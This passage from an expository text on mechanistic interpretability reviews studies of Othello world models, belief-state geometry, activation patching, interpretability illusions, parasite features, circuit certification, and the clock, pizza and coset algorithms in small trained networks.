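The nonlinear probe did only slightly better than the linear one on the untrained network, so its greater power does not explain its success on the trained networks. The ranking also agrees with the behavioural evidence, since the network trained on championship games was the one that failed when other researchers forced it to take detours.

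To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited its hidden states. They changed the activations step by step until the probe's output for one square switched, for example from white to black, and then let the network continue. They compared its highest-ranked moves with the legal moves on the edited board. If five moves were legal, for example, they took the network's top five and counted the illegal ones plus the legal ones that were missing. The average over 1,000 cases was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the edited board, the average was 0.06.

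This is much stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy. In the hand-built network, editing the spare copies would change the probe's output for D1 but not the answer. In the Othello network, the predicted moves changed to fit the new board. Later layers partly restored the original disc, so the researchers had to repeat the edit at each layer up to the last. The board is therefore not stored in one place that the rest of the network reads.

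### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was nonlinear "in an essential way". Nanda and colleagues found that this conclusion depended on the labels. Using the same network, they labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" otherwise. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% with black and white labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that such a probe succeeds even on an Othello network with a single layer.

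The labels "mine" and "yours" carry the same information as "black" and "white" once we know whose turn it is. A disc marked "mine" is black on Black's turns and white on White's turns. If a hidden state records "mine" or "yours" in one number and the turn in another, no weighted sum of the two gives the colour, just as no weighted sum of E1 and E2 gives B2. The network then counts as representing colour as well as ownership only if we allow nonlinear maps.

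Limiting the complexity of a mapping therefore constrains little unless we also limit the labels. Nanda and colleagues describe the danger as "projecting our preconceptions". They imagine a neuron whose activation is the squared distance between two objects. It represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and squared distance is the quantity in Newton's law of gravity.

Interventions worked accurately with both sets of labels, so they did not settle which was better. Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the hidden state, which left an average of 0.10 errors. The earlier method, which used black and white, was much more complex and left 0.12. Better evidence for "mine" and "yours" came from the network's attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier moves. Some heads drew only on every other move,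 which meant they used only one player's moves. This pattern does not depend on any probe, and it suggests that the network computes ownership relative to the player.

### One board and many local rules

An accurate record of the board could come from very different procedures. A programmer would write one rule for flipping discs and apply it to every square and direction. Researchers who examined single neurons in the Othello network found a more piecemeal procedure. One neuron, for example, responds when a player has just placed a disc on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it shifts the record of B4, C4 and D4 towards opponent ownership. It responds regardless of who owns the discs on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and other neurons have to compensate.

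In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for such rules automatically by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activity from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board. In one layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. When the researchers switched off the neurons that responded to one pattern that makes a move legal, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% of cases where a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons contribute in the way the rules describe, but in most cases other parts of the network kept the move's probability from collapsing.

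If this picture is right, the network has a world model without the general rule a symbolic reasoner would have, and flips in different parts of the board lack the common cause that Evans and Davies required. The picture is incomplete, though, because the trees fit fewer than half the neurons in that layer. Singh and colleagues also mention circuits that spread changes of ownership from move to move and do not follow rules of this kind.

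The network may not always need the board either. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the correct legal moves could sometimes be read from an earlier layer than the correct board, even when they checked only the squares that made the moves legal. This became more common towards the end of the game. But editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed its predictions as expected, so the network may combine the board with shortcuts.

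*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* gives another reason for caution. Vafa and colleagues assigned 0 or 1 at random to each Othello board, trained networks further on a few examples, and checked whether the networks gave the same output for different games that led to the same board. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1, no better than an untrained one at 0.71. When they trained a network to output whole boards, its incorrect boards often had the same legal moves as the true ones. Perhaps it had kept only as much information about the board as it needed. However, the extra training changed the weights, as in the experiment on orbits.

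### Later tests of the Othello claim

Some later studies tested whether the result depended on one network or on the use of probes. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) object that probes can pick up spurious correlations and do not show how information is arranged across a network. They trained seven language models on Othello and looked for linear maps to align one model's hidden states with another's. The models' board features were highly similar, even when the maps were learned without information about which states corresponded. Yuan and Søgaard regard this as stronger evidence than probing. The similarity makes it less likely that the result is an accident of one network, but similar networks could also share information that none of them uses.

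*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained single networks on two games with different rules. Probes trained on one game could edit the network's representation of the board in the other almost as effectively as that game's own probes. In another experiment, the two games had the same rules but different symbols for the squares. The probe directions for the two games were nearly unrelated at first, but rotating one set to fit the other raised their similarity to 0.98 out of 1. The same procedure raised the similarity of random directions to 0.68, so a score near 0.68 would not have been evidence that the two sets were related.

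In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) built a probe on Smolensky's tensor product representation, with board squares as roles and "mine", "yours" and "empty" as fillers. It was 99% accurate with little more than half as many parameters as a linear probe, which has a separate direction for each of the 192 combinations of square and filler. But in a baseline test, the same kind of probe was also 99% accurate on artificial hidden states in which each combination had a random code, so its accuracy could not show that the network binds fillers to roles.

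In the probe trained on the real network, the codes for the squares reflected the layout of the board more closely than random codes did. About 60% of the squares with the most similar codes were neighbours on the board, far more than with random codes. Row and column distances explained 54% of the variation in similarity, compared with 24% for random codes. Lee and colleagues still do not claim that the network itself uses tensor products.

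In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) looked for the game's rules rather than the board state. Linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones and identify whether an illegal move broke the rule about empty squares, trapping discs or taking turns. The researchers leave it to later work to test whether these differences affect what the network does.

### Belief states predicted in advance

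In the Othello studies, researchers tried one set of labels and then found that another worked better. But for some tasks, a theory specifies beforehand what the hidden states should look like. One example involves a hidden Markov process, which produces symbols from an internal condition that an observer can't see. The condition changes at random with fixed probabilities and affects which symbol comes next. The best an observer can do is assign a probability to each possible condition and revise these probabilities by Bayes' theorem after every symbol. The list of these probabilities is called the belief state.

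Suppose a process has three conditions, A, B and C. At each step, it has a 90% chance of keeping its condition and a 5% chance of switching to each of the others. It then prints a letter, which matches the condition 80% of the time and is each of the other two letters 10% of the time. An observer who starts out considering the conditions equally likely and sees the letter A should give them probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. If the next letter is B, these become 37.5%, 55.5% and 7%.

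Since the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. We can calculate the point for every sequence of letters before training any network, and for some processes the points form a fractal. According to Cao and colleagues, transformers trained on such processes encode the belief state linearly, so a linear map turns their hidden states into the predicted pattern.

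This is stronger evidence than a probe fitted to labels that someone chose after seeing what worked, because the theory determines which sequences should share a point and how far apart the others should be. A poor match would have counted against the theory. A linear map from a hidden state of 64 numbers to the triangle also has only 130 parameters, so it has little capacity to memorise the 6,561 sequences of eight letters.

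However, some of the match is unsurprising. In the example with three conditions, the next-letter probabilities determine the belief state, so any network that predicts well must have that information by the time it answers. Recent letters also matter most, so even an untrained network might roughly reproduce the pattern, and researchers still need to compare against one. The prediction that the hidden states will have the same geometry as the beliefs is riskier.

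The match also does not show which algorithm the network uses. The transformers that Cao and colleagues describe add up small corrections from all the earlier letters, whereas the obvious program would store its latest belief and revise it after each letter.

### Information, use and error

Geiger and colleagues adopt the three conditions for representation that Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 for research on language models: information, use and the possibility of error.

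Decoding can show that a network meets the first condition if controls rule out a probe that computes the decoded values itself. It can't show that the network meets the second, because a probe can also decode the unused copies in the hand-built network.

Decoding can only partly establish the third. If a probe's output differs from the real Othello board, the network may have the wrong board, or the probe may have misread the right one. The network's illegal moves could help distinguish these cases. If such a move would be legal on the decoded board, the network's own record is probably wrong. This test goes beyond decoding because it uses the network's behaviour to interpret the probe.

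The edits by Li and colleagues address both remaining conditions. After an edit, the hidden state stood for a board that differed from the real one, and the network preferred moves that were legal on the edited board. The experimenters caused this error, but Harding's condition requires only that error be possible.

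## Experiments that intervene on hidden states

Chalmers's counterfactual standard requires each state to lead to the next, however the system came to be in it. A probe can only read states that ordinary inputs have produced, and a behavioural test records only the final answer. The researchers who edited the Othello network's hidden states put the network into a state that its inputs had not produced and observed what followed. Such interventions come closest to testing Chalmers's standard, but they leave many counterfactuals untested, and a successful intervention can mislead researchers about how a network normally works.

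### Ablation, patching and causal scrubbing

Ablation replaces the activations of one part of a network to find out what the rest does without them. The usual replacements are zeros, average activations, random noise, and activations from a run on another input (*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, 2024).

The choice of replacement value can change the result. In the hand-built network for the equality puzzle, the third and fourth hidden units record whether the second pair matches. Setting both to zero makes the network treat the second pair as a match for every input, because matching pairs also produce (0, 0). Setting each unit to its average over the sixteen inputs, which is 0.25 for both, makes the network treat the second pair as different for every input. Accuracy is 50% in both cases, but the network gets opposite halves of the inputs right.

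*Causal Scrubbing*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues for replacing activations with those from a randomly chosen input, because these keep their usual range of values and lose only their connection with the current input. Replacing them with zeros or averages can put the model into states it was never trained to handle.

Patching also takes activations from another run, but usually to change an answer in a predicted way. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". We save one component's activations from that run and insert them while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps it recall where landmarks are. This is an interchange intervention, and Geiger and colleagues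 propose treating "patching" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms.

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis by swapping in hidden values from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that the answer shouldn't change. In the circuit with three checks, we could replace the units for the second pair with their values from any other input that has the same B2. If the pair is (1, 0), for example, we could use the values from an input where it is (0, 1). We could also replace anything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with its value from a random input. The more the network's performance drops, the worse the hypothesis. But a hypothesis that treats every detail as relevant allows no swaps, so it passes automatically. Redwood Research also acknowledges that the method can't eliminate every incorrect hypothesis, because it checks only which inputs count as equivalent at each step.

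### Counterfactuals that remain untested

Some hidden states, such as the averages in the ablation example, never arise from any input. Our rule was that B2 is 1 when the third and fourth units are equal, so (0.25, 0.25) should mean that the second pair matches, yet the network behaves as if the pair differs. A rule that sets B2 to 1 only when both units are zero agrees with ours on all sixteen inputs and also fits this state. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid the problem by leaving the mapping undefined for intermediate states that no input produces. This is reasonable for predicting the network's ordinary behaviour, but it makes it easier for a network to count as implementing the reasoner.

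Their hand-built network takes three shapes, so it has 81 possible inputs. There are 6,561 ways to combine an input with one donor (the input that supplies the replacement activations) and 531,441 ways to combine it with two, one for B1 and one for B2. They provide a program that checks that the network matches the algorithm. With ten shapes, two donors would give a trillion combinations. Nobody can list all the inputs to a language model, so researchers test a sample, which may miss inputs that cause failures, as (200, 0, 1, 0) does in our smaller network.

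Experiments should test changes in combination because one part of a network may back up another. Suppose a network stores the gap within the second pair twice, and its next layer uses whichever copy is larger. Deleting either copy alone would change nothing, but deleting both would ruin the network's comparison. Someone who tested the copies one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

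### States that an intervention distorts

Even a swap between two ordinary runs can create a hidden state that no ordinary run would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that a network's natural hidden states, plotted on two axes, fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. The same can happen with any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes. They also tested three popular methods on real models, including a version of distributed alignment search, which finds an alignment map by training, and all three produced hidden states that differed from the natural ones.

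This is harmless for many purposes if later layers respond to the new state as they would to a natural one. A small network that Grant and colleagues built shows how it can be harmful. The network adds up three hidden units and answers A if the total is positive and B otherwise. On natural inputs of class A, only the first or second unit is active. To change the answer from B to A, the researchers added the average difference between the two classes' hidden states, a common way to steer a model. For one kind of B input, this raised the total to 0.5 and changed the answer to A, but all of the 0.5 came from the third unit, which no natural input activates.

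They then extended the network with a third answer, C, and a number that represented context. The same edit still gave A when this number was below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1, it gave C, although the unedited network never answered C in that range. An experimenter who tried only values below 0.75 would have thought the edit was safe.

Grant and colleagues suggest penalising unnatural states while training the alignment map. In artificial tasks, maps trained this way worked better on classes of input left out of training. The penalty lowers the risk of activating unused pathways but does not remove it, and the researchers have no general method for telling harmful distortions from harmless ones.

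### The interpretability illusion

Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can work perfectly along a direction that a network does not use. Their example has one input, x, and three hidden units with the values x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x. Only the third unit passes x to the output, because the first has no effect on the output and the second, which could affect it, is always zero.

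Suppose the input is 1 and we patch in a value from a run where it was 5. The hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). If we patch only along the direction halfway between the first two units, the difference of 4 in the first unit is split between them, which adds 2 to each and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had replaced x, although the third unit still holds 1.

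Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They looked for it in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to name the person who received something. They used distributed alignment search to find a single direction that recorded which name came first. They searched both a block of units that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task and the main hidden state passed on by the layer containing that block. They patched along each direction, then repeated the patch without the part of the direction that could not affect the next calculation.

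| What they patched | Fall in the preference for the right name | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| The whole block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Best direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Best direction in the main hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ineffective part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of 100% would leave the model with no preference between the names on average. The direction in the block lost most of its effect when the researchers removed a part that should not have mattered, while the direction in the main hidden state lost little. They expect such illusions to be common because blocks like this one have many directions with no effect on later layers. This block has 3,072 units but passes only 768 numbers to the rest of the model, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions have no effect.

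Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the word "illusion". They argued that a good direction can also have an ineffective part, because the ways hidden states vary need not match what the next layer uses. In the network with three units, the good direction is the third unit alone. When they removed its ineffective part and repeated the patch from 5 into 1, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so this good direction would fail the test.

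That figure depends on leaving the remaining direction at its shortened length. If we patch everything along it, as Makelov and colleagues describe, the output is 5 for both the good direction and the misleading one. Neither version of the test singles out the misleading direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues point out that the roles of the directions here depend on the choice of axes, and that rotating the hidden layer can make the misleading direction the one that carries x. They think this defence of the misleading direction is less plausible for real models, where the rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

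The two groups also interpret the results for GPT-2 differently. Wu and colleagues count a patch that switches 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often share a task, so a component matters if patching it removes nearly half of the model's preference, even if this rarely changes the answer alone. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may do no more than insert one memorised answer. The GPT-2 results are therefore weak evidence that illusions can produce high scores in practice, but better evidence that a search can find an effective direction in a part of the model that contributes little, since patching the whole block did not lower the model's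 preference at all.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a later study, did report high scores. It describes a false variable made from two real but unrelated directions. One separates the inputs into two groups, and the other steers the output. An alignment map can join them so that changing the first changes the second, although the network never connects them.

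One example uses a deliberately absurd grammar rule in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural verb. A competent model of English does not follow this rule and continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". Adding a unit that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections would not change the model's behaviour.

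We can work through the trick with simple numbers. Let g be the new unit, with −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine. Let n be the direction that controls the verb, so that the model writes "is" if n is negative and "are" if it is positive. Now re-describe the state with two new coordinates, u = g and w = n − g. This map is linear and invertible, since g = u and n = u + w. Then we swap only u:

| State | g | n | u | w | Verb |
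|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | is |
| The woman | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | is |
| The man, with u from the woman | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | are |
| The woman, with u from the man | −1 | −3 | −1 | −2 | is |

Changing the man's u to the woman's makes the verb plural because the map adds u to w when it converts the coordinates back. The map therefore makes gender appear to control number. With these numbers, a rotation alone could move n from −1 to 0 at most, which is the border between the two verbs. To move n past that border, the map also has to stretch the space, unless the two genders start further apart.

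Sutter and colleagues proved that a suitable linear map exists if one direction separates the two groups clearly enough, another direction steers the output, and the states within each group are close together compared with the gaps involved. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. The earlier theorem was about unrestricted maps, and these results show that allowing only linear maps does not always avoid the problem it identified.

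Real models do not need an added unit, because they already have directions that separate subjects by gender. In Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, the researchers found a map that let the subject's gender strongly influence the verb's number. This map rotated the hidden state and then applied a linear map to two of the new coordinates, so it was only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

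This rule is easy to reject as a description of the model, because without the patch the model still writes "is" after "the woman". The risk of being misled is greater when the proposed algorithm is plausible and the model already gives the right answers.

Their second experiment was of this kind. It used Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta that gets more than 99% of two-digit sums right. One obvious algorithm adds the ones digits, records whether to carry a 1, and adds the carry to the tens. To test for the carry, we can give the model 27 + 64, which equals 91 and needs a carry, and patch in the carry value from 18 + 11, which doesn't need one. The model should then answer 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find such a variable, but a search using the more flexible map found one that worked well.

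The researchers then removed the two dimensions the map had found, and accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two dimensions at random left it at 99.12% on average, give or take 0.13 points. If the ones digits are random, 45% of sums need a carry, so a model that had lost information about carrying should have made far more mistakes. The result is strong evidence that the model did not depend on these dimensions for carrying, but it is not conclusive, because language models sometimes compensate for removed parts.

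Sutter and colleagues also devised a geometric test. They moved the hidden state to points all over the plane formed by the two dimensions and recorded how the answer changed. For the carry, sums with and without one were separated along one diagonal, but both groups were in a region where the model's answer stayed the same. Moving along the other diagonal changed the answer by 10. The direction that separated the inputs was therefore at right angles to the one that changed the output. In the table above, g and n are related in the same way.

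For comparison, they applied the same kind of map to the ordinary rule that plural subjects take plural verbs. Singular subjects lay in the region where the model produces singular verbs, and plural subjects lay in the region where it produces plural verbs. The same direction could both separate the inputs and steer the output, as expected of a variable the model uses.

Right angles are only a warning sign of a parasite. Sutter and colleagues have no complete account of what makes two directions causally unrelated, and they note that the model may still store a carry in some nonlinear form. But they also used the carry direction to change sums by amounts other than 10, which changing a carry would not do in any sensible method of addition.

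The checks that the earlier work suggests can also miss parasites. Makelov and colleagues looked for a part of the direction with no effect on later layers, but a model may use gender for other purposes, such as choosing between "he" and "she". Grant and colleagues looked for unnatural hidden states, but the patched state for "the man" in the table has g = 1 and n = 1, which is the ordinary state for "the women".

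### What a finite number of interventions can certify

Whatever a patch means, researchers also need to know how often it works. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, ask how many interventions it takes to establish a claim about a network's mechanism. Their answer depends on the information distance, D\*. It measures how much one trial of the best available experiment helps, on average, to distinguish the real mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false. If α is the highest acceptable chance of asserting a false claim, a procedure that is sure to assert the true claim eventually needs at least

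log(1/α) / D\*

trials on average. If D\* is zero, no number of trials is enough. This happens, for example, when an experiment records only outputs and two mechanisms always produce the same ones. He and colleagues constructed such a pair of networks, and recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right one after about 17 trials.

Suppose the claim is that swapping a certain set of components changes the answer as predicted more than 90% of the time, and α is 5%. If the true rate is 95%, D\* is about 0.0167 and the minimum is about 180 trials. If the true rate is 91%, the minimum is about 5,200. This minimum grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and the threshold. Just trying a batch of prompts and reporting the success rate can easily lead to false claims. In simulations of this practice with 100 prompts, claims that were false by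 half a percentage point were still asserted 38% of the time.

He and colleagues used the same kind of swap to measure the size of circuits. They trained 30 small recurrent networks to report whether a sequence contained an odd number of 1s, and all 30 were 100% accurate. The smallest set of hidden units whose swap worked more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. GPT-2 small needed three attention heads for indirect object identification, while five models with the same architecture, trained from different random starts, each needed two. Different sizes don't prove that the algorithms differ, because circuit size also depends on the threshold, and two networks could run the same algorithm with one spreading a variable over more units.

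They then audited seven language models with between 0.4 and 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were indirect object identification, naming a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions. The researchers used a search to find small candidate sets of attention heads. Before starting the live test, they recorded each claim and how many interventions they expected it to require. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions was within the predicted range for 89% of them. Three models from the same family named capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but one needed exactly two heads and the other two needed exactly three.

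Each certificate covers only the claim that, on new pairs of prompts drawn the same way as the test pairs, swapping at least one of the proposed sets works more often than the threshold. The 5% limit on error applies to each claim separately, though all the certified sets also passed on a further sample. A certificate does not extend to other kinds of prompts or establish what the heads compute.

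A certificate also tests a mapping that was chosen by other means. The search supplied the sets of heads, and the statistics only measured how often the swaps worked. He and colleagues note that the same method would apply unchanged to learned subspaces. It could therefore correctly certify that the parasitic carry in Llama changes sums by 10, without revealing that the model adds in some other way.

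### Predicting answers from located variables

Researchers can also test a variable they have located by checking whether it helps them predict what a model will do with new inputs. Huang and colleagues used such variables to predict when a language model would succeed on altered tasks. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, takes the variable's value from the model's processing of the new input and inserts it into its processing of several familiar inputs that it answered correctly. If the answers change as they should under the proposed algorithm, the model probably computed the variable correctly for the new input, and its answer to that input is likely to be right.

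On the familiar version of the price task, an ordinary probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones scored 0.955, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. When lira signs replaced dollar signs, the ordinary probe fell to 0.627 and a probe trained on the located variable fell to 0.693, but counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.856. Testing the variable's effect on the answer apparently helped beyond just knowing where the variable was.

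Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten altered settings. It did less well on familiar questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where the model's own confidence predicted correctness slightly better. Huang and colleagues think this is because questions about law and algebra share little except their format, so the proposed algorithm covered only a small part of what the model did. The method needs the model's answer to a new input before it can judge whether that answer is right, so it does not predict the answer.

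Other attempts to use a model's internals for prediction have been less successful. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents tools for reading a model's activations and asked them to predict how edits to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. These agents did no better than agents that had only read the transcript. That study looked at unexpected behaviours, while Huang and colleagues chose tasks for which researchers had already proposed and tested at least part of an algorithm.

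Huang and colleagues also found that variables with higher interchange-intervention accuracy were generally better predictors of whether the model would answer familiar inputs correctly, except when that accuracy was near 100%. Some variables in early layers strongly affected the answer but were poor predictors of whether it would be right, probably because the model computed them correctly even when it went wrong later. The researchers suggest that when two candidate locations for a variable have similar intervention scores, we should prefer the one that better predicts the model's successes and failures. One could apply the same test to the carry in Llama. If the model used those two dimensions to carry, their contents should help to predict which unfamiliar sums it gets wrong.

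## Small networks whose workings have been read in full

Interventions show the effect of changing part of a network, but often not how that part works. In a network with few enough weights, researchers can trace the arithmetic from input to output. This makes small networks the most direct test of the mechanistic account, which requires organised components that carry out an algorithm's steps. Even so, different teams have sometimes reported different algorithms in the same kind of network.

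### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition wraps around to zero at a fixed number, as the hours do on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network first memorised these pairs and got the rest wrong, but after about 10,000 passes through the training data it began to answer nearly all the others correctly.

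According to Nanda and colleagues, the network uses trigonometry to add two numbers modulo 113. It represents each number as a point on a circle, 14/113 of a turn further round than the number before. On this circle, 100 is at 140.2° and 50 is at 70.1°. The angles add up to 210.3°, which is the position of 37. A programmer would get the same answer by adding the numbers and subtracting 113 if the total was 113 or more.

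The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle, not the angle itself, so it has to combine them using identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Here that gives (−0.77 × 0.34) − (0.64 × 0.94) = −0.86, the cosine of 210.3°. Each possible answer then gets a score, which is the cosine of the angle between its own position and this point. The right answer, 37, scores 1. But 45 is only 3.2° away and scores almost as much, so the network uses five circles with different step sizes and adds up the scores:

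| Step, in 113ths of a turn | Score for 37 | Score for 38 | Score for 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The table counts all five circles equally, while the real network gives some of them more weight than others.

Both the weights and interventions on the network support this reading. The weights that turn the last layer of neurons into scores consist almost entirely of sines and cosines with these five step sizes. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula that used only one of the steps, and replacing those neurons with their formulas did not change the network's accuracy. Removing any of the five steps from the scores made the network much worse, while removing everything else from them reduced its error by 70%.

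Nanda and colleagues also used their analysis to track how the network changed during training. The trigonometric method developed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs jumped only when training removed the memorised part. For thousands of steps, the network contained both a partial lookup table and a general method, but its test accuracy barely reflected the general method.

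The method is general in the sense that it works for pairs outside the network's training data. It is less clearly symbolic, because the network learns a separate position for each of the 113 numbers. It therefore cannot handle a number it was not trained on, and it does not treat numbers as strings of digits with reusable parts.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this method the clock algorithm and reported that some networks use another one. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, and in one version they fixed the attention mechanism to weight both numbers equally. This network seemed to average the two points on each circle instead of adding their angles.

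A clock face shows how averaging positions can add numbers. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies in the direction 15° clockwise from the top. Doubling this angle gives 30°, the position of 1, which is three hours after 10 o'clock. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre of the clock. The midpoint is therefore the same for 1 and 7 as for 2 and 8, although the answers should be 8 and 10. Zhong and colleagues named this method the pizza algorithm because the midpoint lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza.

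Both algorithms compute the same function, but they predict different scores. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers on a circle, the scores for a possible answer c are:

- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor lowers the pizza's score when a and b are far apart on a circle. When the researchers isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. One circle gave the right answer 32.8% of the time and three together 91.4%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

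McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) have since argued for a single account in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, starting from the Chinese remainder theorem. A number from 0 to 90 is fixed by its remainders on division by 7 and by 13. For example, only 10 has remainders 3 and 10. A prime such as 59 can't be split up like this, but a neuron can still respond to a band of numbers close together on its circle. The right answer is in the bands for all the circles, while a wrong answer usually falls outside some of them. They found this pattern in many networks of different types and depths. They describe it as a template, so clock and pizza could be two ways of filling in the details.

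Some of the same researchers later went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), arguing that the clock does not arise in practice. They examined groups of neurons that share a step size in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the same flat disc, which is what averaging produces, whereas a clock should produce a ring. They also proved that the ring can't occur at this stage if each neuron's input is the sum of one wave that depends on *a* and another that depends on *b*.

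A shared first stage does not by itself explain why Zhong and colleagues measured 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network, on a scale where 1 means that the score for the right answer does not depend on the distance between a and b. The dispute is also partly about how much detail an algorithm should include. Under Seiller's definition, one network can implement both a coarse algorithm and a finer one, so the remainder template could be right whichever side is right about the clock. But researchers also disagreed about a question of fact, whether the activations form a ring or a disc, even though they could inspect every weight.

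### Matrices or cosets

A more direct disagreement concerned networks that combine permutations. There are 120 ways to shuffle a row of five cards, and doing any two shuffles one after the other has the same effect as a single shuffle. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to take two shuffles and output the equivalent single shuffle.

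The researchers concluded that the networks use representation theory, a branch of mathematics that represents operations such as shuffles as matrices. On this reading, the network looks up a matrix for each of two shuffles, multiplies them, and scores every possible answer by comparing its matrix with the product. The right answer scores highest. Adding angles on a circle is a special case, because a rotation can also be written as a matrix. In their main network, two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the outputs. One set contained four-by-four matrices, and the other was a single number that recorded whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps.

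In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up but argued for a different mechanism, in which neurons test whether the combined shuffle belongs to a particular coset. A coset here is a set of shuffles with something in common, such as moving the card in place 5 to place 1.

Suppose the first shuffle moves the card from place 5 to place 2. It ends in place 1 only if the second shuffle moves the card in place 2 to place 1. A neuron can check this by giving the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It takes the value of the place whose card the second shuffle moves to place 1, and subtracts the value of the place where the first shuffle left the original card. If the result is zero, the original card ends in place 1. If the second shuffle instead moves the card in place 4 to place 1, the result is −2 − 2 = −4, so the original card ends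 somewhere else. The network turns negative results into zero, so it needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect this case. Checks for all 25 combinations of starting and finishing place are enough to identify the combined shuffle.

Stander and colleagues examined 228 networks trained on shuffles of five or six cards. More than 99% of the neurons showed some grouping by cosets, and most showed it almost perfectly. They then replaced the rule that turns negative results into zero with one that drops the minus sign, which should let one neuron do what had taken two. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the average error fell by a factor of about five million. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except for the number that marks whether a shuffle is even or odd, and showed that the outputs of a network that counts cosets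 would correlate with the matrix scores even without matrix multiplication.

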